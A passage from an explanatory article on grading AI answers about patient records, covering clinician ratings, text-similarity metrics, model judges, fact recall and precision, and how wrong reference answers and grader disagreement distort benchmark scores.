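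A team can test reviewers with less work by planting errors in the drafts before review. For example, it might add 20 false statements and delete 20 true facts. If the reviewers catch 18 of the false statements but only 9 of the deletions, their catch rate for omissions is 45%. They might also mark 10% of the unaltered drafts as incomplete. If all those verdicts are right and real omissions are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the true share of incomplete drafts is about 0.10 / 0.45 = 22%.

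## Grading a model's answer

Once the reference answers exist, a person or a program judges the model's answers, and the grading method can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini's answer about pancreatitis, for example, was true but left out two admissions. A clinician asked only whether it was correct, or only whether it was safe, might pass it, but a grader who counts facts would give it half marks for recall.

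### Marking and ranking by clinicians

For MedAlign, Fleming and colleagues had nine clinicians grade the answers of six systems from 2023. The clinicians could read the whole record and didn't know which system had written each answer. They marked an answer incorrect if it was clinically inappropriate given the record, contained an error that would change the clinical interpretation, or failed to address the request. All other answers counted as correct. The clinicians then ranked the six answers to each request, with ties allowed.

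| System | Tokens it could read at once | Marked correct | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading the whole record in pieces | 32,768 | 65.0% | 2.80 |
| GPT-4 | 32,768 | 60.1% | 2.75 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 51.8% | 3.11 |
| Vicuña-13B | 2,048 | 35.0% | 3.92 |
| Vicuña-7B | 2,048 | 33.3% | 3.93 |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 2,048 | 31.7% | 4.49 |

No MedAlign record fits into the 2,048-token context window of the three small open models, so they received only the end of each record. Clinicians still marked about a third of these models' answers correct. Some requests can be answered with little information from the record. For example, all six systems correctly drafted a short report on a normal chest X-ray.

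GPT-4 got more answers right when it read the record in pieces, but it ranked slightly better when it read only the most recent part. A content filter probably explains the mismatch. Microsoft's service blocked 44 of the 303 requests for at least one version of GPT-4, probably because the records describe parts of the body. Fleming and colleagues counted the resulting error messages as wrong answers. Reading in pieces helped somewhat, because when the filter blocked one piece, GPT-4 could keep the answer it had drawn from the others. Without those 44 requests, the version that read only recent text led by 69.9% to 68.3%. Counting blocked requests as failures makes sense for a hospital that would have to use the same filter, but it is a poor measure of how well GPT-4 reads.

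A clinician can also mark a poor answer correct. When asked whether a patient had ever been on a statin, GPT-4 (reading the record in pieces) replied that she had struggled to tolerate statins, but it named only simvastatin, one of the four statins in the reference answer. It went on to her cholesterol results, hip pain, a blood clot and the removal of a fatty lump, and stopped mid-sentence. The clinician marked the answer correct because it established that she had taken a statin.

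The three criteria for an incorrect answer don't mention omissions. An incomplete answer counts as incorrect only if the grader notices the missing information and thinks that including it would change the clinical interpretation.

### Text similarity as a substitute

Fleming and colleagues also tested whether a program could reproduce the clinicians' rankings. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.44 means that the rankings agree on 72% of pairs and disagree on 28%.

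| Compared with a clinician's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, if no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Another clinician | 0.44 | 72% |
| COMET | 0.37 | 69% |
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 67% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 64% |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. MPT-7B-Instruct's answer to the statin question, "No, she has never been on a statin before," shows why that is a weak test. Seven of its nine words, all but "no" and "never," appear in the same order in the first clinician's reference answer, which begins by stating that she has been on a statin before.

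COMET, a neural network developed to evaluate translations, agreed most closely with the clinicians. It also received excerpts from the record. COMET ranked the three families of models in the same order as the clinicians did, but GPT-4 was easy to separate from the small models because it was so much better. COMET did not reliably reproduce the clinicians' preferences among the versions of GPT-4 or between the two Vicuña models, and a team choosing between two good systems needs those finer distinctions.

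### Safety ratings without a reference answer

In September 2026 OpenAI began letting hospitals connect ChatGPT to Epic, a widely used EHR system. According to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), physicians evaluated ChatGPT's responses in 27 clinical uses, including medication review, clinical timelines and handoff summaries. Across 4,363 ratings, they judged 99.1% of responses safe.

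OpenAI does not define "safe" or mention any reference answers. It also doesn't report how often physicians agreed or how often responses left something out. (A second evaluation, in which more than 93% of responses had "good" or better accuracy, covered public healthcare data, not patient records.)

Omissions are harder to spot than false statements, and without a reference answer the physician has to search the record for them. Suppose 10% of responses leave out something important and physicians notice one such omission in ten. They would call 1% of responses unsafe and 99% safe. The published figure could therefore come from a system that rarely omits anything important or from one that does so in 10% of responses.

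The average can also hide poor performance in a single use. About 39 of all the ratings were "unsafe," and each use had about 160 ratings if they were evenly spread. If all 39 had come from medication review, almost a quarter of that use's ratings would have been unsafe, and the overall figure would still be 99.1%.

### Whole answers or single sentences

Graders can judge an answer as a whole or one sentence at a time. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using 100 general health questions from users of a health app, none involving a patient record. Each question had three answers, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six other physicians, in two groups of three, rated the answers both ways. For the sentence-level ratings, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences from each answer.

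| What the physicians rated | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Whether it communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges reflect two ways of combining the sentence ratings. Bologna and colleagues conclude that graders should judge correctness sentence by sentence and relevance across the whole answer. That is plausible, because a physician can check one claim in isolation but often needs the rest of the answer to see why a sentence is there.

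The evidence on correctness is weaker than it looks. Physicians' agreement on individual sentences may be high mainly because nearly every sentence was correct. The agreement measure, Randolph's kappa, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, regardless of how often each category is used. Sentences averaged about 0.97 out of 1 for correctness. If about 97% of verdicts were "correct," physicians who gave verdicts at random in that proportion would agree on 94% of sentences, for a Randolph's kappa of about 0.91. The physicians' actual kappa was no higher. For whole answers, the same calculation gives about 0.68, slightly below the 0.74 they reached.

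Rating answers sentence by sentence seemed to reduce a bias toward longer answers. The physician-written answers were the shortest, and they scored 0.78 for correctness when graded as a whole but 0.99 when graded by sentence. Graders reading whole answers may have marked down correct but short answers because they contained less information.

Rating individual sentences took almost twice as long as rating whole answers (460 seconds per answer compared with 239). Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results had a correlation above 0.8 with those from six sentences. Graders can find false statements this way, but not a missing hospital admission, because no sentence in the answer mentions it. Bologna and colleagues suggest that agreement on risks was low for a similar reason, since graders have to think of what the answer should have included.

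### Counting facts

A reference answer makes omissions easier to find, because the grader can go through it fact by fact. In BRIE, Cahoon and colleagues split both the reference answer and the model's answer into single facts, then calculate fact recall and fact precision:

fact recall = reference facts that the model's answer supports / all reference facts

fact precision = facts in the model's answer that the reference supports / all facts in the model's answer

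A text supports a fact if the fact must be true whenever the text is, so the wording doesn't have to match. Each fact scores 1 if supported and 0 if not. Suppose the model's answer supports four of the reference's five facts, and the reference supports four of the answer's ten facts. Then recall is 4/5 = 0.8 and precision is 4/10 = 0.4.

Deleting the six extra facts would raise precision to 1 and leave recall unchanged. Adding more true facts would lower precision but might raise recall, so a model that lists everything it finds has an advantage on recall. Both scores also depend on how the information is split into facts. If the reference lists the normal lipase results of June and August as two facts and the model's answer combines them into one, the same information counts twice for recall and once for precision.

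All facts have equal weight, so leaving out a severe penicillin allergy lowers the model's score as much as leaving out the date of a routine scan. Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

BRIE tests nine models in up to five set-ups each, for 38 combinations in all. Fact recall ranged from 0.28 to 0.78 and precision from 0.17 to 0.63. The table gives recall when each model read as many of the most recent notes as it could fit.

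| Model | Fact recall |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.78 |
| Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.5 397B and Qwen 3.5 27B | about 0.74 each |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.68 each |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.43 |

Most of the models scored too close together to rank with confidence. Even the best combination missed more than a fifth of the reference facts. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote long answers, with a precision of only 0.43.

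The models' precision was low mostly because they added true information that the reference left out. Cahoon and colleagues checked answers to 50 questions from every combination and found that 99.2% of the sampled facts were faithful to the record. A benchmark that reported only precision would make the answers look much less faithful than they are.

The 99.2% applies to single facts. If errors are independent, an answer with ten facts has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰) of containing at least one that the record doesn't support. A program did this check, and it accepted a fact if it found at least one supporting passage. If a 2019 note says a patient takes metoprolol, the program could accept a statement that she takes it now, even if a later note records that her doctors stopped the drug.

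Recall was lower for questions that required combining several events than for single-event questions. The gap averaged 0.12 when models read the most recent notes and was 0.20 for agents that searched the record step by step. Searching for passages close in meaning to the question did at least as well overall as reading the recent notes, with 69% less text. In one case, a model using this search found the bacterium that caused a patient's last urinary infection and the antibiotics used to treat it. When given the recent notes instead, the same model mixed up two admissions and missed the laboratory report.

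### Model judges

Cahoon and colleagues couldn't have people grade 508 answers from each of 38 combinations, so they used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as a model judge. They tuned its instructions on ten answers and tested it on 50 others, which two people with training in clinical informatics also judged fact by fact.

The judge also compared pairs of answers for completeness, relevance and concision. Model judges can favor whichever answer comes first, so Cahoon and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. Two physicians compared 50 of the same pairs. The table gives kappa for both tests.

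| Judgment | Judge and first person | Judge and second person | The two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reference fact in the answer? (recall) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Is the answer's fact in the reference? (precision) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Which answer is more complete? | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Which answer is more relevant? | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Which answer is more concise? | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

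The judge agreed with people on recall and precision nearly as well as people agreed with each other, which supports using it for BRIE's main scores. The evidence for using it to compare relevance is weaker, because the judge matched one physician barely more often than chance and the two physicians agreed poorly with each other. On concision, the judge was clearly worse than a second physician.

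Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. If a judge misses 15% of the facts an answer contains and wrongly credits it with 5% of the facts it lacks, a model with a true recall of 0.80 would score 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.69, and one with a true recall of 0.60 would score 0.53. The ranking is correct, but both scores are too low and the gap between the models shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. If the judge misses a larger share of the facts in long answers than in short ones, the ranking could also be wrong.

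### Agreeing with the majority

Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, reports much higher agreement between a model judge and physicians. Basu put 301 MedAlign questions to several models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini mark each answer correct or incorrect against the clinician's reference. Three physicians, who did not see the judge's verdicts, then marked 79 of the answers. They agreed moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa 0.566), and the judge matched their majority verdict on 96.2% of the answers (kappa 0.911).

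A judge can agree with a group more than the group's members agree with each other, because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes. Suppose three physicians mark each answer correct or incorrect, each is right 88% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time. The majority is right when at least two of the three are, which happens 0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 = 96% of the time.

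| Comparison in the example | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two physicians | 79% | 0.58 |
| A fourth physician and the majority | 85% | 0.70 |
| A perfect judge and one physician | 88% | 0.76 |
| A perfect judge and the majority | 96% | 0.92 |

The example comes close to Basu's figures, which don't prove that the judge grades better than a physician. Basu compares the judge with the majority of three physicians, but compares the physicians only with one another. A fourth physician, no better than the other three, would also agree with the majority more than any two of them agree with each other. A fair test would compare both the judge and a fourth physician with the same majority.

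The high kappa could also come from shared mistakes. If the reference answer is wrong, a judge and three physicians who all grade against it will agree on the wrong verdict. The kappa therefore supports only the claim that the judge applies the reference answer much as most of these physicians would.

The test was also small, with 79 answers. The judge differed from the majority on three of them, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 11%. Basu chose the answers to include a balance of the judge's own categories, so the rate may differ on an ordinary mix. The judge was less reliable at explaining why an answer failed. The physicians' consensus confirmed 83% of its omission labels and 73% of its hallucination labels.

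### Strict and lenient graders

In another of Basu's tests, two physicians marked the same 100 answers, chosen to overrepresent borderline cases. One accepted an answer if its core matched the reference, and the other required full agreement in substance. The lenient physician passed 26 answers and the strict one passed 13. The lenient physician passed one answer that named just one of the five cancer screenings the reference recommended.

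The judge passed 14 answers. Its kappa was 0.957 with the strict physician and 0.572 with the lenient one, and the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.559. Basu treats the strict standard as the relevant one, which is reasonable for a study of failures. But reporting only the 0.957 would hide that another qualified grader gave the model double the score.

The grading standard may help explain why newer models seem to do worse on MedAlign than older ones. GPT-4o answered 26.2% of Basu's questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 30.2%, whereas Fleming and colleagues' clinicians passed 51.8% of GPT-4's answers when it could read only 2,048 tokens. Basu also gave the models only about 2,000 tokens of each record. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 four times as much text did not raise its score, and no other model was tested that way. The prompts and the exact set of questions also differed between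 the studies, so the grading standard may not explain the whole gap.

Strict pass-or-fail grading also makes questions with long answers harder to pass. Basu's main finding is that accuracy falls as questions need more reasoning steps. GPT-5.4's accuracy, for example, falls from 37.8% on questions that need a single fact to 23.5% on those that need a synthesis of four or more sources. Suppose a model finds each required fact 80% of the time. It would pass 80% of questions that need one fact but only 0.8⁴ = 41% of those that need four, even though its fact recall is 0.8 on both. This effect could explain some of the decline but is unlikely to explain all of it, since BRIE counts facts separately and still finds lower recall on questions that combine several events.

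Basu also checked whether GPT-4o-mini favored GPT-4o, a model from the same company, by having Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 regrade GPT-4o's 301 answers. The number marked correct went from 79 to 78, so there was no sign of favoritism. The two judges disagreed on 33 answers, but their disagreements almost canceled out in the total. On the 42 questions that need three reasoning steps, one judge marked ten answers correct and the other marked six. Changing the judge may therefore change the scores for particular kinds of question even when the overall score stays about the same.

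### Juries and judges without a reference

Some benchmarks average the scores from several model judges. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* uses a jury of three models, which score each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. MedHELM, a set of 37 medical benchmarks, applies the jury to those with free-text answers, including MedAlign.

To test the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers. The test measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters' scores match perfectly and near 0 when their scores are unrelated.

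| Comparison | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Jury and clinicians | 0.47 |
| BERTScore and clinicians | 0.44 |
| Clinicians with each other | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L and clinicians | 0.36 |

The jury agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other, but so did BERTScore, a text-similarity measure. The clinicians agreed so little that their level of agreement was easy to exceed. With 56 answers, the jury's lead of 0.03 over BERTScore could easily be due to chance. The answers came from one benchmark on writing clinical notes and another on patients' health questions. None involved a question about a patient's record, so the jury's grading was checked on different tasks from the ones it scored in MedAlign.

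MedHELM also reports that, on two benchmarks, the jury gave similar average scores whether or not an automatic filter had flagged the reference answer as possibly faulty. MedHELM interprets this as a sign that the jury can grade reliably despite imperfect references. It could equally mean that the jury makes little use of the reference, which would be a drawback for a benchmark whose references contain facts the jury has no other access to.

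Without a reference, model judges, like clinicians, have trouble judging whether an answer is missing content. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which five open models judged 1,080 answers to patients' general health questions. On average, the models matched the experts' verdict 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fit the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% on whether it had missing content. One model matched the experts on missing content only 13% of the time.

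Language models can grade well when they have the source text and a detailed scoring guide. In another study that Genovese and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3-mini scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians. It took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes.

VeriFact also uses a model judge with access to the record. It splits a text into statements, searches the patient's notes for evidence on each, and has the judge decide whether the notes support it. Genovese and colleagues report that VeriFact's best set-up matched the clinicians' verdicts on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. A hospital could run such a check on every answer without anyone writing a reference answer. But the check covers only what an answer states, so it would find support for both of the pancreatitis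 attacks that Gemini named and would not detect that the admissions in June and August were missing.

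## What clinician disagreement and wrong references do to a score

A model loses marks whenever its answer differs from the reference answer, even if the reference is wrong or both answers are reasonable. To interpret a score, readers therefore need to know roughly how many references are wrong and why clinicians disagree about them.

### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | What an adjudicator can do |
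|---|---|---|
| Missed fact | One oncologist doesn't find the note about a second course of carfilzomib | Find the note and correct the answer |
| Slip | A clinician reads "2021" and types "2012" | Check the record and correct the answer |
| Different strictness | One physician accepts an answer that names one of five recommended screenings, and another rejects it | Apply one standard throughout |
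| Different clinical judgment | Two oncologists disagree about whether the cancer or its treatment is the greater risk | Choose one view |

Adjudication can correct missed facts and slips because the adjudicator can check the record to see who is right. It can also make graders equally strict, as a written rule could, but neither proves that the rejected standard was wrong. When clinicians' judgments differ, adjudication only hides the disagreement, and another adjudicator might have chosen the other view. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* recommends a panel of physicians because it depends less on any one of them, but a majority verdict also hides the minority's view.

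A count of disagreements doesn't show what caused them. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two oncologists rated proposed lung cancer treatments for 50 invented patients as supported, partially supported, unsupported, or impossible to judge from the information given. They agreed on 34 cases (kappa 0.553), but the sample deliberately included many difficult cases.

The oncologists' written reasons suggest that much of the disagreement was about the rules. In seven of the 16 disputed cases, one oncologist followed the written definition and called the case impossible to judge because information such as earlier treatment was missing, while the other thought the genetic evidence was enough. Three more disputes concerned a drug that was approved but perhaps not the best choice. Two concerned very frail patients, where one oncologist considered how well patients tolerate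 the specific drug and the other followed the rule that such cases need review. Ashrafi and colleagues left all 16 unresolved. An adjudicator who enforced the written definitions would have settled most of them without more information about the patients.

Adjudicators who review only disagreements also can't correct errors that every annotator misses. In a study of chatbot answers to medical questions, Cecil and Freedman found that a single first-round annotator caught only 21% of the errors in a reference set adjudicated by medical experts. If two annotators each miss 79% of errors independently, both miss 0.79² ≈ 62% of them, and those never reach an adjudicator. Finding errors in long chatbot answers may be harder than answering a question about a record, so the 21% figure doesn't apply directly to record benchmarks. Cecil and Freedman also acknowledge that they can't separate simple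 mistakes from real disagreement.

### The effect on yes-or-no questions

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of yes-or-no questions correctly, a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, and the model is equally likely to be right whether or not the reference is. The model earns a mark when its answer and the reference are both right, which happens a(1 − e) of the time. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must match, so the model also earns a mark when both are wrong, which happens (1 − a)e of the time.

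measured score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a(1 − 2e) + e

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, the score is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A perfect model would score only 0.90. The second form of the equation shows that gaps between models shrink to 1 − 2e times their true size.

| Share of references that are wrong | Score if true accuracy is 0.95 | Score if true accuracy is 0.85 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
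| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A reference error rate of 0.04 does little harm to a score. *ObGynLongBench* has about that rate if all four doubtful references in its audit of 100 are wrong, though the table is only a rough guide here because the benchmark's questions are multiple-choice. The harm is likely to be greater in ClinicalBench, where more than half of the audited references have defects.

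A team that knows *e* can calculate the true accuracy as a = (measured score − e) / (1 − 2e). In practice, it has to estimate *e* from an audit, and small errors in the estimate matter. If an audit of 100 references finds ten wrong, the 95% confidence interval for *e* runs from about 5% to 18%. A measured score of 0.86 then implies a true accuracy of 0.90 if *e* is 5%, 0.95 if it is 10%, and 1.00 if it is 14%, so the audit is too imprecise to distinguish a perfect model from one that gets a tenth of the questions wrong.

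Wrong references also make a benchmark effectively smaller. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many imperfectly labeled test items provide as much information as one perfectly labeled item. They assumed, as above, that the labeler's error rate is known and that the labeler and the program err independently. In the example with a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, the variance of the corrected estimate is 0.86 × 0.14 / 0.8² = 0.188 per question, about four times the 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 with perfect references. The benchmark therefore needs 100 questions to provide as much information as about 25 with perfect references.

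The formula preserves the ranking of models if fewer than half the references are wrong and the errors affect every model alike. The errors may affect models differently because they can cluster in one type of question, as ClinicalBench's do. For example, a benchmark might have equal numbers of questions about past conditions and current medications, with 30% of the references about past conditions wrong.

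| | Past conditions | Current medications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, true accuracy | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Model B, true accuracy | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Model A, measured score | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Model B, measured score | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Model A is better, but Model B gets the higher score because the faulty references remove most of Model A's advantage on past conditions. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports similar reversals in image recognition. When label errors are common, the model with the highest score on the original labels is less likely to be the best on the corrected labels.

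### Free-text answers

Wrong references shrink the score gaps between models less in free-text questions than in yes-or-no questions, because two wrong free-text answers rarely match. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, a share *e* of the references are wrong, and a wrong answer matches a wrong reference with probability *c*, the measured score is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ec, and gaps between models are multiplied by 1 − e − ec. With *e* = 0.1 and *c* close to zero, a model with a true accuracy of 0.95 scores about 0.855, and gaps are multiplied by about 0.9. In yes-or-no questions, where *c* = 1, the corresponding figures are 0.86 and 0.8.

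A free-text reference can also be partly wrong. Suppose a record has ten relevant facts, and the reference contains eight of them plus two false ones. An answer with all ten true facts has a recall of 8/10 and a precision of 8/10. An answer with only the eight true facts in the reference has the same recall but a precision of 8/8, so it ranks higher despite being less complete.

A score can be badly wrong when the target is rare and the reference omits most instances of it. Cecil and Freedman tested GPT-5 as an error detector against different references. Among the sections on which all first-round annotators agreed, only six were labeled as errors, and GPT-5's precision was 2%. When the reference included medical experts' decisions on disputed sections, the same output had a precision of 90%. The 90% is probably too high, since the experts could read GPT-5's comments before deciding. Even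 so, a team that relied on the first-round labels would have rejected a useful detector because of apparent false alarms.

Cecil and Freedman also found the problem outside their own dataset when they applied the same method to part of MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers that experts had checked. GPT-5 flagged some sections that the original labels treated as correct, and medical experts judged that 78% of these contained an error, though they used a broader definition of error than MedExpert did.

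### When the model and the reference make the same mistakes

All the calculations so far assume that the model's errors are unrelated to the reference's. That is unlikely if the model drafted the reference, or if both the model and the clinician were misled by the same copied line in a note. For yes-or-no questions, the general formula is:

measured score = 1 − (model errors + reference errors − 2 × shared errors)

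Each quantity is a share of all questions. The formula subtracts shared errors twice because a question that both the model and the reference get wrong counts in both error rates but doesn't lower the model's score. If the model's true accuracy is 0.95 and 10% of the references are wrong, the model scores 0.85 if it shares none of its errors with the reference and 0.95 if it shares all of them.

A model that is wrong on exactly the same 10% of questions as the reference scores 1.00, and a perfect model scores 0.90. Working backward is correspondingly uncertain. If the measured score is 0.86 and 10% of the references are wrong, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96. (Lam and Stork also derive upper and lower bounds for cases where errors are not independent.)

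Wrong references probably inflated the automatic score for medication questions in ClinicalBench. A program scored answers by looking for expected keywords, and Stinard separately judged 120 of the full system's answers. On the 15 questions about medication changes, the program passed every answer, while Stinard judged none fully correct. The references for these questions confused drugs given in the hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge. The system's answers apparently named the same drugs, which was all the program checked. On questions about past conditions, the program passed only 46.7% of answers, while Stinard passed 86.7%. Overall, the program passed 55.0% and Stinard 62.5%. These figures are fairly close because the program's errors partly cancel out.

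### The myeloma system's 115 divergent answers

Few studies check the record to see which was right when a model and a reference disagree. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* did so for one run of its agent. The references came from two oncologists and an adjudicator. The agent's answer fully matched the reference on 354 of 469 questions, and a senior hematologist classified the other 115. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those counts.

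| | Level 1 (one document) | Level 2 (several documents or dates) | Level 3 (a medical rule) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 179 | 90 | 469 |
| Clinically significant error | 14 | 12 | 7 | 33 |
| Clinically insignificant error | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| Partially correct | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Both answers defensible | 9 | 12 | 18 | 39 |
| Agent right, reference wrong | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
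| Technical failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Full matches | 83.5% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| Full matches, defensible answers and wrong references | 89.5% | 84.4% | 82.2% | 86.1% |

Counting the 39 defensible answers and the 11 cases with a wrong reference as correct raises the score from 354 (75.5%) to 404 (86.1%). Most of the increase comes from the defensible answers; the 11 cases with a wrong reference add only 2.3 points.

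The recount also narrows the gap between Level 1 and Level 3 from 23.5 points to 7.3, because half of the 36 divergent answers at Level 3 were defensible. Much of the apparent drop on complex questions therefore comes from questions that specialists could reasonably answer in more than one way. The agent made clinically significant errors about as often on simple lookups (7.0% of questions) as on Level 3 questions (7.8%).

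The 86.1% is probably too favorable, because the review could only raise the score. Nobody checked whether the 354 matching answers were correct, and the agent and the oncologists could have overlooked the same note. If 11 of the matches (3%) were wrong, they would cancel out the 11 wrong references. Two reviewers checked the agent's citations in a sample of 96 answers, about half of them matches, and found that the cited documents fully supported every matching answer. That is reassuring, but a later document could still contradict the cited one.

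The classification also depends heavily on one person. The hematologist who sorted the 115 answers had drafted the question templates and adjudicated the references, and was not formally blinded to the system's performance. A second oncologist classified 46 of the answers without seeing the hematologist's verdicts. Their kappa was 0.667 for the six categories and 0.802 with the categories grouped into three levels of severity. This is good agreement, but the second oncologist was one of the four who had supplied the original answers, so the check was not fully independent of the references.

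The 86.1% is also not comparable with the other systems' scores of 71.5% to 75.8%, because nobody reviewed those systems' divergent answers, many of which may have been defensible too.

### Is an error rate equal to experts' disagreement good enough?

The researchers counted 57 errors by the agent that were either clinically significant or clinically insignificant, or 12.2% of the questions. The oncologists had 64 disagreements in the same two categories, or 13.6%. The researchers call these rates comparable, but 58% of the agent's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the oncologists' disagreements. The similar rates therefore may not mean that the agent is about as good as an oncologist.

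The two percentages also measure different things. An error by either oncologist can cause a disagreement, so the disagreement rate reflects two people's errors, while the agent's rate reflects only its own. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes annotators' observable agreement with each other from their true accuracy, which nobody can observe directly. On yes-or-no questions, two people who are each wrong 7.35% of the time, independently, disagree 13.6% of the time (2 × 0.0735 × 0.9265).

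The last column below is based on the simpler assumption that exactly one of the two oncologists was wrong in each disagreement, and that each made half of the errors.

| | Agent's errors | Disagreements between two oncologists | Estimated errors by one oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant | 33 (7.0%) | 12 (2.6%) | 6 (1.3%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 24 (5.1%) | 52 (11.1%) | 26 (5.5%) |
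| Total | 57 (12.2%) | 64 (13.6%) | 32 (6.8%) |

On this estimate, the agent makes about as many minor errors as one oncologist but more than five times as many serious ones. The estimate leaves out mistakes that both oncologists made, so it understates their errors. If all 11 wrong references were serious errors by both oncologists, each would have about 17 serious errors (3.6%), still half the agent's number. The hematologist may also have judged the agent's errors more harshly than disagreements between colleagues. Correcting for that could narrow the gap, but the bias would have to be large to close it.

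The researchers report the difference in severity and acknowledge that measuring the experts before adjudication may favor the agent. A fairer test would score the agent and another oncologist on the same questions against the same final references.

### Three physicians, three different gains

Graders' strictness can change a study's conclusion even when they all see the same answers. Stinard and two outside physicians graded answers to 50 ClinicalBench questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered each question twice, once without any of the patient's record and once as part of Stinard's full retrieval system. The physicians didn't know which answer was which.

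| Grader | Correct without the record | Correct with the full system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 28% | 64% | 36 points |
| Senior outside physician | 24% | 54% | 30 points |
| Outside resident | 64% | 66% | 2 points |
| Majority of the three | 40% | 64% | 24 points |

The graders roughly agreed about the full system but differed mainly over the answers written without the record, which the resident passed more than twice as often as the others. Across all 100 answers, the resident used "partially correct" 10 times, while the senior physicians used it 22 and 29 times. The resident often marked answers as correct when the senior physicians considered them incomplete.

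A model that hasn't seen the record can still give a cautious, medically sensible answer. Whether a grader marks it correct depends on whether they are judging if it is reasonable or if it is right about this patient. Stinard planned a ten-item practice round, which might have exposed this difference in grading, but replaced it with written instructions.

How the grades are combined also matters. If "partially correct" counts as a pass, the gain under the majority grade falls from 24 points to 12 and is no longer statistically significant. With only the outside physicians' grades, the gain is 22 points if both must call an answer correct and 10 if one is enough. Stinard's main result is the 22-point gain, which has the advantage of excluding the system's designer, but Stinard chose it only after the data were in, in response to a reviewer's criticism.

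With only 50 pairs of answers, the resident's grades are compatible with a gain of up to about 22 points, so they don't show that the system is useless by the resident's standard. But the results do show that a reader who saw only one physician's grades could have formed a very different view of the system. An adjudicator would have produced a single number, but it would have reflected the adjudicator's idea of "correct."

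### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations with a chatbot, provides much more data on graders, though it doesn't involve patient records. Physicians decide whether a response meets a criterion, for example about when to refer someone to emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and most cases had two graders. About 77% of responses passed, so two graders would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and their kappa works out to roughly 0.38.

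Differences in individual strictness explained very little of this disagreement. Which physician graded accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The contrast with ClinicalBench may come from the task, since HealthBench's physicians apply a narrow criterion with two options, whereas ClinicalBench's three physicians had to decide how complete an answer must be to count as correct. One unusual resident also has a large effect when there are only three graders.

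The criterion accounted for another 15.8% of the variation, which left 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret that remainder as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, or inconsistently from one occasion to the next. But their statistical model has no term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad responses that both physicians graded alike. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance within cases of 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. That is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18, so disagreement is still the largest part of the variation, but well below 81.8%.

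A separate group of physicians labeled some conversations as missing context or ambiguously worded, and others as uncertain only because medicine has no clear answer.

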